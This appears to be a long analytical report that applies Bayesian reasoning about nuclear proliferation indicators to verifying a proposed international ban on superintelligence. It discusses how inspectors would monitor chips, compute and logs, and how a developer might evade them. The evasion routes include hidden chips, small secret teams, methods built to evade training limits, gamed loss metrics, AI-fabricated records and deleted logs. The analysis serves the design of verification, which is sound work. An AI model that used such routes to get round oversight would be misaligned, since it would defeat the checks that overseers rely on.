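In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 1,000 states have a weapons programme, so the base rate is 5%. 90% of the states with a programme buy high-speed cameras, and so do 60% of the others. That gives 45 buyers with a programme and 570 without one. Since 45 of the 615 buyers, or about 7%, have a programme, the purchase barely changes the analyst's estimate.

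The analyst can add further evidence more easily by using odds and multiplying them by each likelihood ratio in turn. A 5% chance equals odds of 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio for the cameras is 90% ÷ 60%, or 1.5. Suppose the analyst learns that the state's scientists have done a calculation with no known use outside a weapon, and then sees a document connecting their work to a missile project.

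| Evidence | Probability with a programme | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a programme afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 5% |
| Camera purchase | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Weapon-specific calculation | 40% | 2% | 20 | 61% |
| Document linking the projects | 30% | 1% | 30 | 98% |

The 2% and the 1% allow for mistaken or forged reports. The result depends heavily on these figures, as it did for the document linking Iran's two projects. If the chance of seeing the linking document without a programme were 10% instead of 1%, its likelihood ratio would be 3, and the final chance of a programme would be 83%.

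### Three reports from one source

As with the Agency's sources on Iran, the analyst can multiply the three ratios only if the reports are independent. If one government supplied them in a single file, one forgery could account for all three. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody would supply a false file of this kind, whether or not the state had a programme. The likelihood ratio for the whole file is then roughly:

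L = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 6.4

Three independent reports would have multiplied the odds of a weapons programme by 900, raising its probability to 98%. The single file multiplies the odds by about 6, which raises the probability to only 25%.

Testing the file on details that a forger would probably get wrong would help much more than another incriminating page from it, which would add little because a forger could have written that page too. If the file passed and the 2% fell to 0.1%, the chance of a programme would rise to about 84%. The uranium at Varamin was such a test of the Iran documents, although Iran says somebody planted it.

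### How many states have tried

The 5% in the example was invented, but researchers have counted real programmes. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, lists some 31 countries known to have at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched a programme and ten acquired deliverable weapons. (Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen launches, so even the basic count is not quite fixed.)

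The base rate these counts give depends on which states are compared. In *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity*, Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011) assembled data on more than 150 countries. If 17 of about 150 countries launched a programme at some point, the base rate is about 11%. Among the countries that explored the idea, it is 55%. The rate at which countries start a programme in a given year is far lower, roughly 0.15%, because the dataset has about 11,200 entries, mostly one for each country and year.

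The choice of base rate can matter more than the evidence. The single file in the example would make a programme about 45% likely with a base rate of 11%, and about 89% likely with a base rate of 55%. An analyst who chooses the higher base rate because the country already looks suspicious would be counting the file twice if the file is the only reason for that suspicion.

### Statistical models of proliferation

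Political scientists have tried to improve on a single base rate by estimating which kinds of state seek weapons. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a weapon into exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will take a step in a given year if it has not already done so. In the results that Coles and colleagues summarize, a high level of industrial capacity multiplied the yearly chance of acquiring weapons by about 24, and a long-running rivalry with another state multiplied it by about eight. An alliance with a great power reduced it by 64%. Only the result for industry was statistically significant by the usual standard in this model, which is unsurprising given how few states have acquired weapons.

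Jo and Gartzke modelled starting a programme separately from possessing weapons. They found that security threats and technology helped explain why states started programmes, while security, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states ended up with weapons.

Coles and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors feeding into it. The network combined a state's motivation, its nuclear capability and the barriers created by treaties and inspections. Experts at their laboratory supplied the probabilities. The team entered data from past years and compared the network's output with Singh and Way's record of which states were uninterested in nuclear weapons and which were exploring, pursuing or acquiring them. The output matched this record better when the network used both technical and political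 factors than when it used either kind alone.

The network also calculates how much learning the value of each factor would reduce an analyst's uncertainty, on average. This is useful alongside the likelihood ratio because strong evidence can be rare. A signed order to build a bomb would have an enormous ratio, but inspectors almost never find one, so a plan that depended on finding it would be poor.

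This was a weaker test than a real forecast, because the experts presumably knew which countries had sought weapons. Coles and colleagues acknowledged that their model was not perfectly calibrated and that it described a country at a single moment, leaving out how other governments might react.

They also measured how closely each country's nuclear technology rose and fell with its pursuit of weapons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Iraq scored 0.77, Iran 0.49, South Africa 0.39 and South Korea 0.25, so technology was evidently a better guide to intent in some countries than in others. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* also finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that these programmes create political obstacles to pursuing them.

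Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, objected that programmes' start and end dates are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether other dates would change their results. For example, well-placed sources put the start of South Africa's military purpose anywhere from 1973 to 1978. Montgomery and Sagan also objected that the models leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to measure.

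A model can fit past cases well and still predict badly. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that most proposed variables explain past proliferation poorly and that even fewer improve predictions. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, responded to the same weakness by building a model to predict cases not used to fit it. Even such a model may predict poorly if, as Kaplow argues elsewhere, why and how states seek weapons have changed over time.

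At best, these models provide a better starting point than a flat 5%. They do not estimate how much more likely a weapons programme is than an oil company to order a particular detonator, which is the ratio an inspector needs.

### What an intelligence estimate was worth

Enough old intelligence estimates are now public to calculate a likelihood ratio for the estimates themselves. Miller (2021) compared almost 200 US assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, with what those countries did. Close to 80% were correct. Miller does not give the ratios below, but they can be calculated from the accuracy rates in the study's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

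| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real moves towards weapons that US agencies predicted | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Share of other cases in which they predicted one anyway | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a prediction | About 1.1 | About 10 |

The agencies caught about the same share of real cases in both periods, but in the 1950s they predicted proliferation almost as often when it did not happen as when it did, so a warning from 1958 contained almost no information. The agencies assessed some countries many times, including West Germany and Japan 20 times each, so the real number of independent cases is much smaller than it appears in the table.

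Miller concluded that the agencies had learned from their early failures. New spy satellites are a less likely explanation, because they mostly photographed countries the agencies had not misjudged. Of the satellites' main nuclear targets, only China and Israel were assessed both before and after 1958, and the assessments became more accurate for China but less accurate for Israel.

Other researchers disagree about which way the errors usually go. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War had been too pessimistic. Alexander Bollfrass, who compared several countries' intelligence records, wrote in Good Authority that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The findings may be compatible, since Yusuf looked at forecasts of how nuclear proliferation would develop, while Bollfrass mainly described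 estimates of how far particular programmes had got.

Better intelligence collection does not necessarily correct errors about intent. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* examines what US, British and West German intelligence wrote about India and Argentina. Analysts described nuclear facilities better when they knew more about them, but more intelligence about intentions did not reliably help them understand those intentions better.

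Analysts who lack data must estimate probabilities by judgement, and people tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of almost 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. The officials were giving quick survey answers, so formal estimates may well be better. But an official who sees only a 10% chance that a state with no weapons programme would do something may be putting it much too low, which would make the likelihood ratio too high.

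### How each kind of indicator did

The four countries provide six episodes to compare. Four were weapons efforts: Iraq in the 1980s, South Africa, South Korea in the 1970s and, if the Agency's findings and the archive are accurate, Iran before 2004. The other two, Iraq in 2002 and South Korea's laser enrichment in 2000, were not weapons efforts as far as anyone knows.

The best indicator was a state body that brought the design of an explosive together with plans for its material or delivery. Each weapons effort eventually had one, and nobody has found anything similar behind Iraq's tubes or South Korea's lasers. This test is partly circular, because a body that coordinates warhead design with a supply of uranium is close to what people mean by a weapons programme. These bodies were also hard for outsiders to detect at the time. Armscor's factory was almost invisible, and most of the details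 about the AMAD Plan first came from a single government. So although finding such a body is strong evidence of a weapons programme, US agencies learned in Iraq that failing to find one is weak evidence that no programme exists.

Six episodes are also too few to support a rule. An indicator that was unrelated to weapons but appeared in four of the six episodes would have a one in 15 chance of matching exactly the four weapons efforts. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because it is easy to choose an indicator after seeing which cases it fits.

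Procurement was a poor indicator when analysts asked only whether a weapons programme could use the goods. It was more useful when they compared an order with the purpose the buyer claimed. The French plant could make far more plutonium than South Korea's stated research purpose implied, while Iraq's tubes matched the dimensions of a rocket Iraq already made. A long record of purchases may not help, since Bollfrass found that intelligence assessments were typically less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports.

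Weapon-specific research should be far more likely to appear in a weapons programme than in other work, but inspectors had trouble confirming Iran's core calculations, and South Africa's first nuclear explosive could have been for mining. A documented link between projects can settle some of these doubts. Only Iran's case depended on such a link, so we can't tell from these countries how often one would mislead.

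Concealment occurred in all six episodes, so it could not distinguish between them. Argentina, which is not one of the six, built a secret uranium enrichment plant that only about a dozen people knew about in full. Many scholars took the secrecy as a sign of weapons intent. Bollfrass thinks Argentina probably never intended to build weapons and that the uranium was likely for naval propulsion. Historians still dispute this, but the plant's layout was poorly suited to producing weapons material, which is better evidence of intent than the secrecy.

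Inspectors who had access found the quality of a state's explanations the most useful indicator, as long as they could check those explanations against records that would have been hard to alter. Iraq's account of its tubes and South Africa's 1993 account of its uranium passed such checks, while Iran's first list of accidents failed because of its dates. A plausible story without records was easy to invent, as South African officials had shown in 1992.

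However, two of the best-documented accounts came from a government facing invasion and one that wanted to end its international isolation. A state under less pressure might refuse to document an innocent explanation. Four countries are too few to show how often that happens.

### The programmes missing from the table

The table can include only programmes that somebody discovered or a government disclosed, so easily noticed indicators look more typical than they are. As an invented example, suppose that there have been 20 programmes, that half bought key equipment abroad, and that outsiders discovered 80% of those that bought abroad and 20% of the rest. They would know of ten programmes, eight of which had bought abroad, so foreign purchases would seem to occur in 80% of programmes rather than 50%. If 40% of innocent states bought the same equipment, the likelihood ratio would appear to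 be 2 when it was really 1.25.

Most innocent states are also missing. Iraq and South Korea attracted attention because they had done something suspicious, whereas a typical country without a weapons programme has no secret laser experiments. Leaving out typical countries makes indicators look more common among innocent states than they are, which is an error in the opposite direction. Other suspicious states are still the right comparison for an inspector who investigates only suspicious states.

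The larger datasets do not solve the problem. Jo and Gartzke acknowledge in their codebook that there is "little if any clear information" about undeclared programmes. A researcher will probably record a state with an undiscovered programme as having none, and then count its secret purchases as something innocent states do. Iraq might have been recorded this way without the 1991 war and the inspections that followed.

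## What a ban on superintelligence would ask a verifier to infer

Nuclear inspectors have to apply a 1960s treaty that bans making a weapon but protects much of the work leading up to one. No international ban on superintelligence exists yet, so the people drafting one can still decide how much inspectors would have to infer about a developer's purpose.

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are about when to lift the ban. The Statement does not define superintelligence or specify how to detect that a developer is building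 it.

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much more detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt AI development until it is safe to continue. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

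US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

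### Banning an activity or banning an aim

Some of these rules ban an activity that inspectors can measure, and others ban the pursuit of an aim. Another Sanders bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) received in March, would ban an activity by halting the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect the public. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) defines a data centre by its buildings and equipment, so an inspector would not have to ask what anyone planned to compute there. But the bill would also block many data centres that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

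Under the first article of the draft treaty, no party may develop superintelligence "or seek to develop" it, by any means. A developer could break this rule without coming close to succeeding, but to prove such a violation, an inspector would have to show what the developer was trying to do.

Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a presumption. Their draft sets limits on how many operations (individual calculations) a developer can use for training, the process of adjusting an AI model's parameters until it performs well. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorization, inspectors "shall" assume "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Similarly, nuclear safeguards don't require an inspector to prove that missing uranium went into a bomb. Section T of the 2015 Iran deal also defined violations by a list of forbidden work rather than by motive.

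| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Does the developer's purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Somebody is building a new AI data centre | No |
| Draft treaty: training limits | A training run was too large | No, because the draft presumes the aim |
| Draft treaty: research restrictions | The work would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify | Often, because its effects are hard to predict |
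| Draft treaty: ban on seeking superintelligence | The developer was trying to build it | Yes |
| 2026 US bill: ban on superintelligent systems | A system has certain capabilities | Not once the system exists |
| 2026 US bill: penalties for attempts | Somebody tried to break or get round the ban | Yes |

The presumption does not help with a developer who stays under the limits. That developer may still be seeking superintelligence, and inspectors would need other evidence of it.

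The research restrictions also make purpose relevant again. The draft permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems. A team that finds a more efficient way to train a medical model may have found a more efficient way to train other models too. In theory, inspectors would judge the method by its effects, but they would often have to decide before anyone knew the effects, so they would probably ask what the team was trying to achieve. One restricted category explicitly depends on purpose, covering training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits. A company might develop the same methods for an unrelated reason, such as having its chips in several cities.

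Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and includes systems that somebody could easily modify to do it. Nobody can test a system before it exists, so the bill would also punish attempts, with up to 20 years in prison. In criminal law, proving an attempt usually requires proving intent.

The definitions of superintelligence also differ. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while the Associated Press reported only "exceeds". A company that openly aims to match human workers would fall under the first wording but perhaps not the second. The draft treaty sets a much higher threshold, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A verifier could reach opposite conclusions about the same company's aims,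 depending on the definition.

### What inspectors could observe

The draft treaty relies mainly on monitoring chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of specialized ones and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print their finest features, though China is building its own supply chain. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

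The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to make secret training slow. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A developer with 16 of them would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Chips rarely run at full speed, so training would take longer in practice. Several small groups of chips working together would be faster, which is why the draft also restricts research on training across many sites.

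| What inspectors would watch | How they would check it | What they still might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registers, supply records, site visits | What the chips are computing |
| Power and heat | Meters, thermal images | Whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one |
| Traffic between chips | Measuring it, or limiting it with slower cables | Whether a new training method needs less traffic |
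| Declared training runs | Reading the code and data, rerunning some of the work | Whether there are other runs on hidden chips |
| Researchers | Interviews, embedded auditors, protection for whistleblowers | What a small, loyal team is doing |

Some of these checks go much further than nuclear safeguards. A developer planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to give inspectors all of its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods from an approved list, so using any other method would be a violation whatever the developer's purpose.

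Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of most of these researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge.

The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by also letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies.

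### How much would they detect?

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would probably notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people using ordinary hardware to develop a different kind of AI. They call the overall success of their measures "hard to predict".

The difference between large and small projects is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a large project has a 50% chance of exposure through missing chips, 30% through its power use and 40% through a whistleblower. If these chances are independent, the probability that inspectors find it is:

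1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 79%

A small team with no unusual chips or power use might be exposed only by a whistleblower, and with fewer people involved, the chance of that might be 10%. Finding nothing would then be fairly good evidence against a large project but almost no evidence against a small one.

Inspectors would also have to monitor finished models. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to tell whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they did not think this mattered much, because existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. That assumption now looks out of date. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors,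 and proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI. A permitted model in a data centre could be answering customers' questions or designing a better training method. The two might look much the same from outside, so inspectors would have to examine what the model was doing.

### Why arms control might fail for AI

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, argues that two features of a dual-use technology affect whether governments can control it. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, they need intrusive inspections. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If its use is widespread, intrusive inspections will expose many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

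| | Specialized technology | Widespread technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles) | Inspections must be limited, but states need fewer of them (warships) |
| **Uses hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone", where states need inspections they cannot tolerate (cyber weapons, drones) |

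Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and found that states had reached arms control agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone. By their two criteria, AI as a whole seems to belong in the dead zone, because armies, banks and hospitals use the same chips and similar software.

The theory needs some adjustment for superintelligence because the forbidden and permitted projects might both be civilian, but the same reasoning applies. A company trying to build superintelligence and one trying to build a better commercial assistant would probably buy the same equipment and do much of the same work for a long time.

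Inspections would also expose secrets, so the draft treaty would allow less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, and rely more on automated checks. Governments would be more likely to accept this, but a government might also hide a forbidden project in a military data centre.

The theory gives more reason for hope when applied only to very large training runs, which are a small part of AI and need enormous concentrations of chips. A ban on only these runs would have more in common with nuclear safeguards than with a ban on cyber weapons, but it would work only as long as dangerous systems needed very large runs.

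### Is compute like uranium?

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, has some of the properties that make nuclear material useful to inspectors. It depends on scarce equipment that they can count. They could even keep accounts:

unexplained compute = (chips × speed × time) − compute used for verified work

But the errors could be large. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors could not account for 2% of that, the gap would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run above the draft's limit. Inspectors in South Africa had the same problem with depleted uranium. An operator could also blame the gap on chips that had been idle or running slowly.

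Uranium also leaves traces, and inspectors found particles of it at Varamin 16 years after Iran had cleared the site. A training run, by contrast, produces a file that a developer can copy to another country and then delete from the original computers.

The biggest difference is that the amount of compute a developer needs keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year:

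operations needed after *t* years = operations needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, whereas the Agency's significant quantity for uranium does not shrink in this way. A model that would take the developer with 16 chips two years to train today would take about 81 days if training started two years later.

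In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published evidence that this is already a practical problem. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post by 机器之心, says most of the recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations as their threshold for the most advanced models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer.

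This greatly weakens the 10²⁶ threshold as an indicator, even if no one hides anything. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 90% of leading developers once needed a training run above the threshold, and that 5% of other developers carried one out anyway. Finding no such run would have cut the odds that a company was a leading developer to about 11% of their previous value (0.10 ÷ 0.95). If only 20% of leading developers now need one, the same finding would cut the odds only to about 84% (0.80 ÷ 0.95).

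The news is less damaging to the draft treaty, whose limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower. Many of the Claude models described as using "fewer than 10²⁶" may well have exceeded it. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵. But lower limits cover more ordinary work. If governments had to keep lowering them, inspectors would have to visit more universities and small companies, which Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests states would resist.

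The limits may not have to fall as fast as past progress suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Researchers extrapolated that it was about 91 times as efficient at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. A limit on compute would therefore also limit some of the benefit of new algorithms. However, a limit of 10²⁴ operations is far above all of these scales, so a developer just under it could still benefit a great deal.

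Scher and colleagues include research restrictions in their treaty because they expect compute limits to fail without them. The compute limits, which can be measured, therefore depend on the research restrictions, where it is hardest for a verifier to ignore the purpose of the work.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. Inspectors might therefore learn more from a developer's total compute than from its largest training run. But serving many customers also takes a lot of compute, so inspectors would need to know how the developer divides it between research and serving customers.

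### Measuring from inside the company

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. An inspector who only counted chips could easily have missed this acceleration.

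Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not capture reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o1 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o1.

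Developers could also manipulate the metric. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text less well, and so have a higher loss. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, particularly alongside other measures. An inspector who suspected manipulation would have to ask why the developer had trained the model so oddly, which is again a question about purpose.

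*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legal principles that include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself and the same kind of access for outside evaluators as employees have. A trial of such access, in which the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, showed some of its limits. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

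Unless inspectors under a treaty showed such evidence to other governments, those governments would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions. The draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. Each government could then check the conclusions itself, but companies in each country would have to accept that the other country's government might see their secrets.

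## Applying the nuclear indicators to AI developers

If a company kept its training runs under the limits of a ban like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, inspectors would still have to judge what the company intended. Each indicator that outsiders relied on in the four nuclear cases has a rough counterpart at an AI developer. The judgements below about how well the indicators carry over are inferences from those cases, and none of the companies or evaluators named here has proposed them.

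| Indicator | What it might look like at an AI developer | Ordinary reason for the same fact | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | One office directs model design, chips and automated research | A general assistant needs all of them | In part |
| Purchases | More chips and power than the declared work needs | Growth, experiments, spare capacity | In part |
| Weapon-specific research | AI that does AI research, or agents that can do almost any computer task | Cheaper models, products for businesses, safety research | No |
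| Concealment | Secret methods, deleted logs | Competitors, thieves, privacy rules | Only when the company misleads inspectors |
| Explanations that do not fit the record | A stated purpose that conflicts with logs, budgets or dates | Changed plans, untidy records | Yes |

### Teams and the links between them

A uranium project and a missile project have little reason to share a manager, so in Iran's case a document linking the two mattered a great deal. Such links are normal at an AI company, because managers have to plan the data, the chips and the stages of training together to build an assistant that can fix software and answer legal questions. An inspector who found one office doing this would learn only that the company makes general-purpose models.

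A link would be more suspicious if no product needed it. For example, a group with no customers might use a third of the company's chips, report directly to the chief executive, and follow a written plan to build each model mainly to help design the next. A safety team could also have no customers and work separately from the product teams, so the written plan would be better evidence than the organization chart.

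Inspectors might need an insider to tell them about such a plan. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in breach of the treaty banning them, which had no inspectors, and kept the programme secret until defectors exposed it.

### More chips than the customers need

In 1975 US officials compared the capacity of South Korea's planned French plant with its supposed research purpose. An inspector could make a similar comparison at a data centre. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so:

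chips needed = (2 × parameters × tokens per day) ÷ (operations per chip per day at full speed × share of full speed)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and handles 10 trillion tokens a day. If the company's H100 chips run at 30% of full speed, it needs about 156,000 of them to serve its customers. A company with 400,000 would have to explain what the other 244,000 are for. But if the chips run at only 15% of full speed, it needs about 312,000, and the remaining 88,000 could be spare capacity for busy hours. Inspectors would have to measure the speed themselves, because a company hiding another use of its chips would have a reason to understate it.

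Even an accurate count could miss an important change. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic's research, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason the company's models were improving more quickly. An inspector who watched only chips and power would probably not have noticed the acceleration.

### Automated research and general agents

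The closest AI equivalent to Iran's alleged core calculations might be work on AI that improves AI, since many people expect it to lead to superintelligence. But this work also has obvious commercial uses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's report, so its use of automated research isn't secret.

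Suppose that 95% of developers seeking superintelligence automate their own research, and that 80% of other leading developers do too. Finding that a developer automates its research would then be weak evidence that it seeks superintelligence, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Building general agents is no stronger evidence, because businesses also want to buy an AI that can do most office work.

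The *degree* of automation might be more informative than its presence, but it is hard to measure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is compatible with the much lower estimate for the company's models, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. In any case, a high degree of automation shows how fast a company is moving but is weak evidence of where it wants to stop.

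### Secrets kept from rivals and from inspectors

Concealment could not be used to tell the nuclear episodes apart because it occurred in all of them. AI companies have an everyday reason to conceal their work, since a competitor who learns a training method can start using it almost at once. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused to provide the missing evidence. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

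This reason is plausible, and it would be stronger under a ban, because governments would not want such methods to spread either. But a company hiding a forbidden project could give the same reason, and it might be true.

Misleading an inspector is more suspicious. A developer that deletes the logs of a training run a week after inspectors ask for them is probably hiding something. Many companies delete data on a schedule, so inspectors should check whether the schedule existed before their request. Even if it did not, they would face the same difficulty as at Parchin, because the company might be hiding something else, such as its misuse of customers' data.

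### Checking an explanation against the logs

Inspectors could probably learn most from checking a company's explanations. Programmers keep dated records of changes to their code, and the systems that allocate chips can log who used each chip and when. If a company says it trained a model for chemists, inspectors can look for chemistry in the training data and the tests, and for messages from chemists sent before the work began. Power bills and invoices from other companies could provide an outside check, as Iraq's purchase orders did for its account of the rockets.

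Inspectors would need to treat written records more cautiously than they did in Iraq, because an AI model could produce a year of plausible meeting notes in minutes. They should trust logs more if they or a third party copied the entries as they were made.

METR has already compared a developer's public account with its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible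 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These disagreements were about speed and risk, but an inspector could use the same method to judge purpose. The inspector would also have to allow for innocent inconsistencies. Iraq's tube specifications, for example, made little sense until investigators learned about the office politics behind them.

### One developer and five possible aims

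The Agency's payload table compared six explanations for one missile design. The table below does the same for an invented AI developer, with invented grades.

| Observed feature | Commercial assistant | Scientific tool | Military system | Safety research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 50,000 chips and the power to run them | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |
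| Trains a general model just under the legal limit | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Has agents that run AI experiments on their own | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Keeps its strongest model inside the company | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Has no outside users after two years | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Uses its best model mostly to design the next one | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

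The chips, the training run, the agents and the unreleased model don't rule out any of the possible goals. The lack of users counts against an assistant or a scientific tool, although a young company may do research for years before it sells anything. Using the best model mostly to design its successor also counts against a military system, because an army would presumably want the model to do military work.

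A company with an innocent aim can do any of the things in this table, so none of them rules that aim out. In the nuclear case, the Agency could use physical facts to reject some payloads, since a satellite that explodes in the air is useless.

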